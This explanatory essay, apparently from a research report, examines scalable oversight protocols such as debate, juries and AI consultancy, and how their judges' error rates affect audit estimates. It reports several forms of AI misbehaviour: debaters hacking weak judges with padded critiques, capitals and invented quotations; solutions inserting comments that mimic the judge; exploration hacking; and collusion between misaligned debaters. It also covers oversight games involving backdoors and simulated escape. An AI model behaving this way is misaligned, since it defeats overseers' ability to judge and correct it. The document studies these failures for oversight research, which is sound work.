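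These verdicts would make poor audit labels, despite their overall accuracy of 71%. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model got wrong, and only 72 of them answered it correctly. The other 62.5% agreed with the model's wrong answer. For overall accuracy to be 71%, participants must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. An audit would have reported an approval rate of about 77%, very close to the model's true accuracy of 75%, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. With the same error rates, a system that was right 60% of the time would have an approval rate of 74%. In 20 of the 72 correct cases, the model itself supported the right answer during the chat, so not all of them were due to good judgment.

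In the second study, 106 paid freelancers had more time and better tools. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They all saw an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. The half who also received AI-written questions to guide their research were right 73% of the time, and the other half 74%. The guidance may have been poor, because experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

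Researching a question made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of the study, which paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias. A wrong explanation usually contains many true statements, and people may have grown more confident in its conclusion each time they confirmed one of them.

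Another ten people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and were also right 73% of the time. But equal accuracy does not make the labels equally useful. On these questions, an auditor who approved everything would be right 75% of the time with an f of 100%, while one who worked independently and was right 73% of the time, whether or not the AI was right, would have an f of only 27%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, but two others scored near the bottom. The group is too small to prove that auditors should work alone first, though that procedure also helped Zhou's automatic judge.

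Earlier research had been more encouraging. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those conversations for the AAAI version of their paper. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU, each extra turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer, and people did best when they did not consult the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the correlation does not show that the extra turns caused wrong answers. The pattern did not appear in a reading task.

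If that was their strategy, the team's higher accuracy came from knowledge that the model lacked, and it is weak evidence of how well people can check a model. Suppose people know the answers to 30% of the questions, regardless of whether the model does, and defer on the rest. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the team would be right 82.5% of the time, but the people would approve 70% of the model's wrong answers. As models improve, they will know more of what people know, so a growing share of their errors will be on questions where people can only defer.

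The choice of baseline explains part of the difference between these results and those for debate. A judge who always agrees with a consultant assigned to be wrong half the time scores 50%, whereas deferring to Recchia and colleagues' model scored 75%. A protocol can easily beat 50% without exceeding 75%. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a modern leading model. Carro and colleagues' experiment does not provide one, because their consultant also argued for assigned answers. Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-round debate, and they warn that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate protocols.

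### Juries

A dishonest debater can win even if the judge is rarely wrong. In recursive versions of debate, the debaters break a disputed claim into smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can decide. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers judges who are wrong on a small share of questions, when nobody knows which ones. A debater who discovered some of these questions could steer the debate towards them and win.

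Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argue in a 2026 paper on judge hacking that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues describe the argument and test parts of it. Diversity matters because a majority vote cannot remove errors that the jurors share.

To study human juries, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the experiment. Before the debate, 45.8% of the groups would have chosen the right statement in a vote weighted by confidence. Afterwards, 65.3% would have, the highest figure for any human protocol in the study. With a simple majority vote, the figure rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Individual judges in a similar pool were right 61% of the time after reading a debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate, and weighted voting added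 only about 4 points.

The members' initial beliefs mattered much more than the vote. After the debate with weighted voting, groups were right 86.1% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, and 44.4% of the time when most had started with the false one. A jury can therefore preserve a misconception that most of its members share, and choosing people from different places or professions does not help if they all share it.

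Discussion did not make up for a lack of variety among the jurors. In separate sessions, people discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes before giving a final verdict, and their accuracy stayed at 62% to 63%. When the judges were seven copies of one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, a change that could be due to chance. In panels of seven AI judges drawn from different models, it rose significantly, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had told just under or just over half of the judges in each AI panel to hold false beliefs, so these accuracies are lower than the earlier ones for AI judges.

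The identical judges tended to follow the majority. In panels of three identical judges, an outnumbered judge gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time but a wrong one only 17.7%. In mixed panels, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and wrong ones 25.8%. This supports the argument for diversity, but the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Increasing the panel size from three to seven made no significant difference.

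These results only partly test the jury proposal. Carro and colleagues did not try voting with mixed AI panels, and they did not select the human groups for diversity. Their debaters defended fixed statements, so they could not search for a claim that most jurors would get wrong. The 65.3% figure describes performance on typical questions, and a debater free to choose its claims could lower it.

### What these accuracies mean for an audit

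Such a figure can be converted into audit error rates if the evaluated system's answer is one of the two statements, the judges do not know which, and the questions that the system gets wrong are no harder to judge than the others. Under these assumptions, a jury that is right 65.3% of the time has both an f and an m of 34.7%. The table shows what this would mean for two systems, one right 60% of the time and the other 90%. The last column gives the margin of error for the first system's accuracy after the Rogan–Gladen correction, with 400 labels, known error rates and no automatic judge.

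| Source of labels | f | m | Approval, 60% accurate | Approval, 90% accurate | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors in the running example | 30% | 5% | 69% | 89% | ±7 points |
| One judge after a debate | 42% | 42% | 52% | 56% | ±32 points |
| Weighted vote of three after a debate | 35% | 35% | 53% | 62% | ±16 points |
| One person after a chat with the AI | 62.5% | 18% | 74% | 80% | ±22 points |

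The first row is invented and the others come from different sets of questions, so the table can't be used to rank the protocols. It does show that such labels carry little information. With one judge per debate, a 30-point difference in accuracy between two systems produces a difference of less than 5 points in approval. With three judges, the difference in approval is about 9 points, but the human effort triples. The person who chats with the AI is right more often than the jury, but the jury's labels better distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. A grader with equal f and m would have to be right about 82% of the time to be as informative as the auditors in the running example.

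Before debate, the judges were right 41.3% of the time on these questions, so on average a more accurate system would have received a lower approval rate. After debate, approval rose with accuracy. That is a considerable improvement for an audit in which most auditors start with a misconception, although the labels are still too poor to serve as a reference.

The correction also requires the evaluator to know f and m, and these experiments measured them only roughly. With 72 groups, the jury's accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 76%. An evaluator who saw an approval rate of 53% would then have to allow for the system's true accuracy being anywhere from 56% to 86%, even with unlimited audit labels. Measuring the jury on several thousand questions with known answers would narrow that range for those questions and those debaters. A system with a more persuasive defender, or one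 whose developers had trained its debaters to win, would need a new measurement.

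## Whether debate labels hold up under training

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. A judge picks the winner of each debate, and training rewards whatever the winner did. That may be exposing an opponent's errors, but it may also be exploiting the judge's, so error rates measured with untrained debaters may not last. For verdicts to stay accurate while systems train to win them, four things need to be true:

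- Honesty is the best strategy when both sides play as well as they can.
- Training brings the debaters close to that standard of play.
- The judge has no systematic errors for a debater to exploit.
- The judge can settle every subquestion on which a debate may end.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In a recursive debate, the debaters pick a single subclaim to dispute at each step, so the debate follows only one branch of the argument. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can get right answers to any problem in PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a moderate amount of memory but may need an astronomical number of steps. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater always finds the flaw in a false argument.

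In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people about physics questions. The dishonest side could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. The honest debater can reply only that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

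Finding no flaw in an argument is good evidence that it is sound only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the debaters can examine 50 of them. If a single wrong step ruins the argument, they have a 5% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, they will find a wrong step in more than 99% of failed arguments. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the arguments behind many important decisions are short or robust enough to check this way.

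Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that debaters no longer benefit from hiding a flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how probable each subclaim is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins. In the RSA example, the estimator could give both claims a probability of 50%, and the prover could not show that either number was wrong without factoring RSA-2048.

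Under the paper's assumptions, an honest prover with a suitable argument can always win, and an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation than the prover uses. A suitable argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims do not greatly affect the conclusion. For example, an argument that needs 100 independent subclaims to be true is unstable, because its conclusion has a 90% chance of being true if each subclaim has a 99.9% chance, but only a 37% chance if each has a 99% chance. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because nothing in the debate distinguishes them from false ones. In an audit, this would raise the false rejection rate m and make a system whose correct answers depend on unstable arguments look worse than it is. Three of the paper's authors later found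 and fixed an error in how the first version of the main theorem defined stability.

The theorems treat human judgement as an oracle, whose answers are correct by definition. They can therefore show that a short debate reaches the same verdict as a much longer process of human judgement would, but not that the verdict is true.

### Getting there by training

Training may never find the strategy that is best in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) as provers and estimators on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute the result to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models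 learn, and do not think it refutes the theory. However, models this small may simply be too weak to construct coherent arguments.

A capable system might also hold back deliberately. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this exploration hacking. A debater might never try a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about, so training would never reinforce it. Their paper sets out what a developer would have to show before letting an AI system do research inside the company:

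1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing strategy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes errors in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. The setting is one where that many errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make this argument convincingly yet, and they call the lack of a way to rule out exploration hacking a major gap.

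The argument tolerates some errors, so it depends on an error rate. Audits can estimate error rates, but an audit by the same judges could not estimate this one. The main danger that Buhl and colleagues consider in the last step is a system that produces harmful outputs exactly where the judges fail to catch them, and the audit would count those outputs as correct.

### What the judge can settle

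Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an impractical, exhaustive procedure in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. If the theory holds, a short debate gives nearly the same verdict. The accuracy of that verdict depends on the judges. Their random errors should average out during training, but a systematic error, such as a weakness for emotional appeals, rewards the same wrong behavior every time. Carro and colleagues warn that advanced systems may learn to exploit the prior beliefs that swayed many of their human judges.

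A debate can distort an audit even when it reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can report evidence accurately while framing it to steer the judge's interpretation or later judgements. An auditor who reads many debates could carry the influence of that framing from one output to the next, so errors on different outputs would no longer be independent.

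The theory also assumes that debates end on questions with clear answers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that this holds for AI safety research. A debate about whether a new system is safe might come down to how much an experiment on a different model reveals about it, and experts could disagree about that too. Breaking the question down still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original, but nobody knows how often they are.

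Bowkis and colleagues also object that pieces of evidence are often correlated, and existing protocols have no good way to recombine them. Suppose ten studies each have an independent 50% chance of missing a dangerous tendency in a system. The chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the error would hide the tendency from every study, the chance is at least 10%. A judge could assess each study correctly and still approve a badly overconfident conclusion. This objection matters most when each audited output is a long report. A wrong answer with one decisive error is closer to the case the theory covers.

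### Debate training with a weaker judge

The best evidence on debate training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the trained model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

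In the debate version, the model wrote a solution as "Alice" and a critique of it as "Bob". It could reason privately in both roles, but the judge saw only the finished texts. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted the solution, and Bob's was the share that rejected it. In the version without debate, the judge read only the solution.

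| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak | Judge's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell | Fell steadily |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% | Held | Stable for much longer |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Levelled off | No judge |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak accuracy, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They had only three runs without debate and four with it. They consider the stability after the peak more important than the 2-point difference in peak accuracy, with good reason. A developer without the correct answers sees only the judge's reward and cannot tell when to stop training, because that reward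 kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. For pass/fail verdicts, this is the ordinary correlation between verdict and truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The same kind of correlation, between an automatic judge's verdicts and the audit labels, limits how much labelling the judge can save in PPI.

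Without debate, Alice learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or Bob. About 90% of solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the researchers did not see these tricks, though Alice still took mathematical shortcuts. A human auditor would probably notice a comment written to look like the judge's, so the experiment is better evidence about what misleads automatic judges than about the fluent mistakes that mislead people.

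In a run on a fifth of the training problems, the benefits of training on correct answers carried over much less well to new problems, while the ability to win the judge's approval declined less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the problem. This could explain why exploitation spreads so easily.

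They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge less reliable, but letting Alice write a rebuttal brought the model's accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. In another test, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, probably because correct solutions were easier to defend. They call this a relatively mild test, since a system with learned goals might not give them up so easily.

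### Why critiques needed a word limit

These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but Bob still used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations. The researchers had tried prompting Bob to be honest and prompting Bob to make the strongest case against Alice. Bob ended up equally combative either way, since the reward was the same.

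Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. One general reason, given by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, is that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws unless something prevents it. Bob also has the advantage of attacking a finished solution, whereas Alice must write one that can survive any critique. But a word limit restricts honest explanations too, and a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to a judge who could not have found it.

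In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only Bob, using the correct answers. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but was slow to learn how to lead the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 had a less favourable result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and this got worse during training. They point out that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the easier problems, and they think this is why that team weakened it by capping the length of its reasoning. The two experiments also used different models and judges, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

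A less reliable judge can be acceptable in training if solutions become more accurate. Even if the judge rejects most solutions, it may approve correct ones slightly more often than incorrect ones, and the model can learn from that difference. But the same verdicts would make an audit badly misleading. Suppose the system in the running example improves from 60% to 70% accuracy while its critic raises the false rejection rate m from 5% to 50% and lowers the false approval rate f from 30% to 10%. The approval rate would fall from 69% to 38%.

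Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob, the critic, may lie, because a developer discards the critiques after training and keeps only the model's ability to write solutions. When an evaluator shows the critiques to auditors, however, the lies may affect the auditors' labels, so a critic that is useful for training may be a poor assistant for an audit.

Critics not trained to win may be safer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate for labelling answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, with critics free to agree with the answer. In three of five pairings of model and judge, adding a critic cut false approvals by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and barely changed false rejections. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judges at recognising wrong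 answers. In these pairings, the judges also checked the answers less often once they had a critique to summarise. If a critic cut human auditors' false approval rate by 8 points, the gap between approval and truth in the running example would shrink from 9 points to 5.8. The study did not train the critics, so it does not show how long the benefit would last under training.

Debaters can also mislead a judge by agreeing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two AI advisers change their minds and look for the source of their disagreement instead of defending fixed positions. AI judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debate. But the method assumes honest advisers, and if both settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that ordinary debate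 is also vulnerable, because its verdicts are accurate only if both sides try their hardest to win, and already misaligned systems could easily collude.

### Wider capability gaps

A protocol that works for today's systems may fail for stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from deceiving or escaping it. They measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of the time. They then used the results to estimate how skill at each game changes with general ability.

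They then calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points above the first trusted model. Oversight could happen in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every stage has to succeed, so five stages with a 90% chance of success each would all succeed only 59% of the time.

| Game | Chance of successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
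|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from a company | 9.4% |

The chances are lower for still stronger systems. Debate may have done best because, on one set of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading judges. However, these figures are extrapolated from simple games, and the debate game assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. An evaluator cannot convert the figures into f and m because they are not label accuracies, but they are a reason to measure f and m again whenever the evaluated system becomes more capable relative to its judges.

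### Tests on questions with known answers

Researchers can measure a protocol's error rates on questions that its judges cannot answer alone but someone else can. Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it in 2022. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of non-experts and experts. Non-experts label outputs with the protocol's help, and the researchers compare these labels with expert answers that the non-experts never see. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using completed research projects whose results are too recent for the models to have learned.

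An evaluator can reject a protocol that fails such a test, but passing is weaker evidence. The test includes only questions that somebody could check, where a critic can often point to a failed calculation or a missing quotation. Kenton and colleagues warn that when no objective answer exists, judges may have much more trouble telling persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones. The experts who provide the answers can also be wrong, as the audits of Humanity's Last Exam showed.

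Suppose a protocol has an f of 15% and an m of 10% in the test, and its judges then approve 69% of a system's answers to questions that nobody can check. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives an accuracy of 72%. But if f is really 45% on these harder questions, only 53% of the answers are correct. Nobody can tell from the verdicts alone which figure is right, because both produce the same approval rate. Similarly, Bowkis and colleagues point out that when a system is trained on easier tasks, nobody can directly measure how well a skill transfers to tasks whose results nobody can evaluate.

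An evaluator can still reduce how far they have to extrapolate, for example by measuring f at several levels of difficulty or with progressively weaker judges. If f rises, the evaluator should not apply the figure from the easy questions to the hard ones. If f stays flat, that gives some support for extrapolating, but no test can check the extrapolation to questions without known answers.

### What PPI estimates with protocol labels

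When debate verdicts are the audit labels, the PPI interval is valid for the protocol's approval rate, the share of outputs that the judges would approve after the same kind of debate. The table shows a system that stays 60% accurate while its debaters change. The error rates are invented, and the intervals come from 400 debates without an automatic judge. Adding one would narrow the intervals somewhat.

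| Debaters | f | m | Protocol's approval rate | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20% | 10% | 62% | 57–67% |
| Critic has learned to exploit the judge | 10% | 40% | 40% | 35–45% |
| Defender has learned to exploit the judge | 45% | 5% | 75% | 71–79% |

All three intervals are valid for the approval rate with those debaters, but only the first contains the true accuracy. The first does so only by luck, because wrongly approved outputs (8% of the total) nearly cancel wrongly rejected ones (6%).

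The evaluator must also keep the debaters, judges and rules the same throughout the audit, and decide in advance how to count a debate that ends without a verdict. Buhl and colleagues expect prover–estimator debate to return no answer for unstable arguments. If the evaluator drops the outputs whose debates end this way, the rest are no longer a random sample. Counting them as rejections keeps the interval valid for the share of outputs that the protocol approves.

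Two further steps connect this approval rate to the share of outputs that are correct. First, if honest play wins and training comes close to it, the protocol should approve roughly the same outputs as the exhaustive procedure, which is impractical to run. Second, if the judges have no systematic errors and can settle every subquestion, the outputs that the exhaustive procedure approves should be the correct ones.

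Debate can help PPI without these assumptions if it improves the automatic judge instead of replacing the auditors' labels. An AI judge reads a debate about every output, and human auditors label a random sample without seeing the debates. The interval then covers the auditors' approval rate, not the debate protocol's. As long as nobody trains the debaters or the judge on those labels, a critic that exploits the AI judge makes the interval wider but not invalid. If debate raised the correlation between the judge's grades and the audit labels from 0.58 to 0.7, unlimited automatic grades could at most double the effective number of labels, compared with multiplying it by 1.5 without debate.
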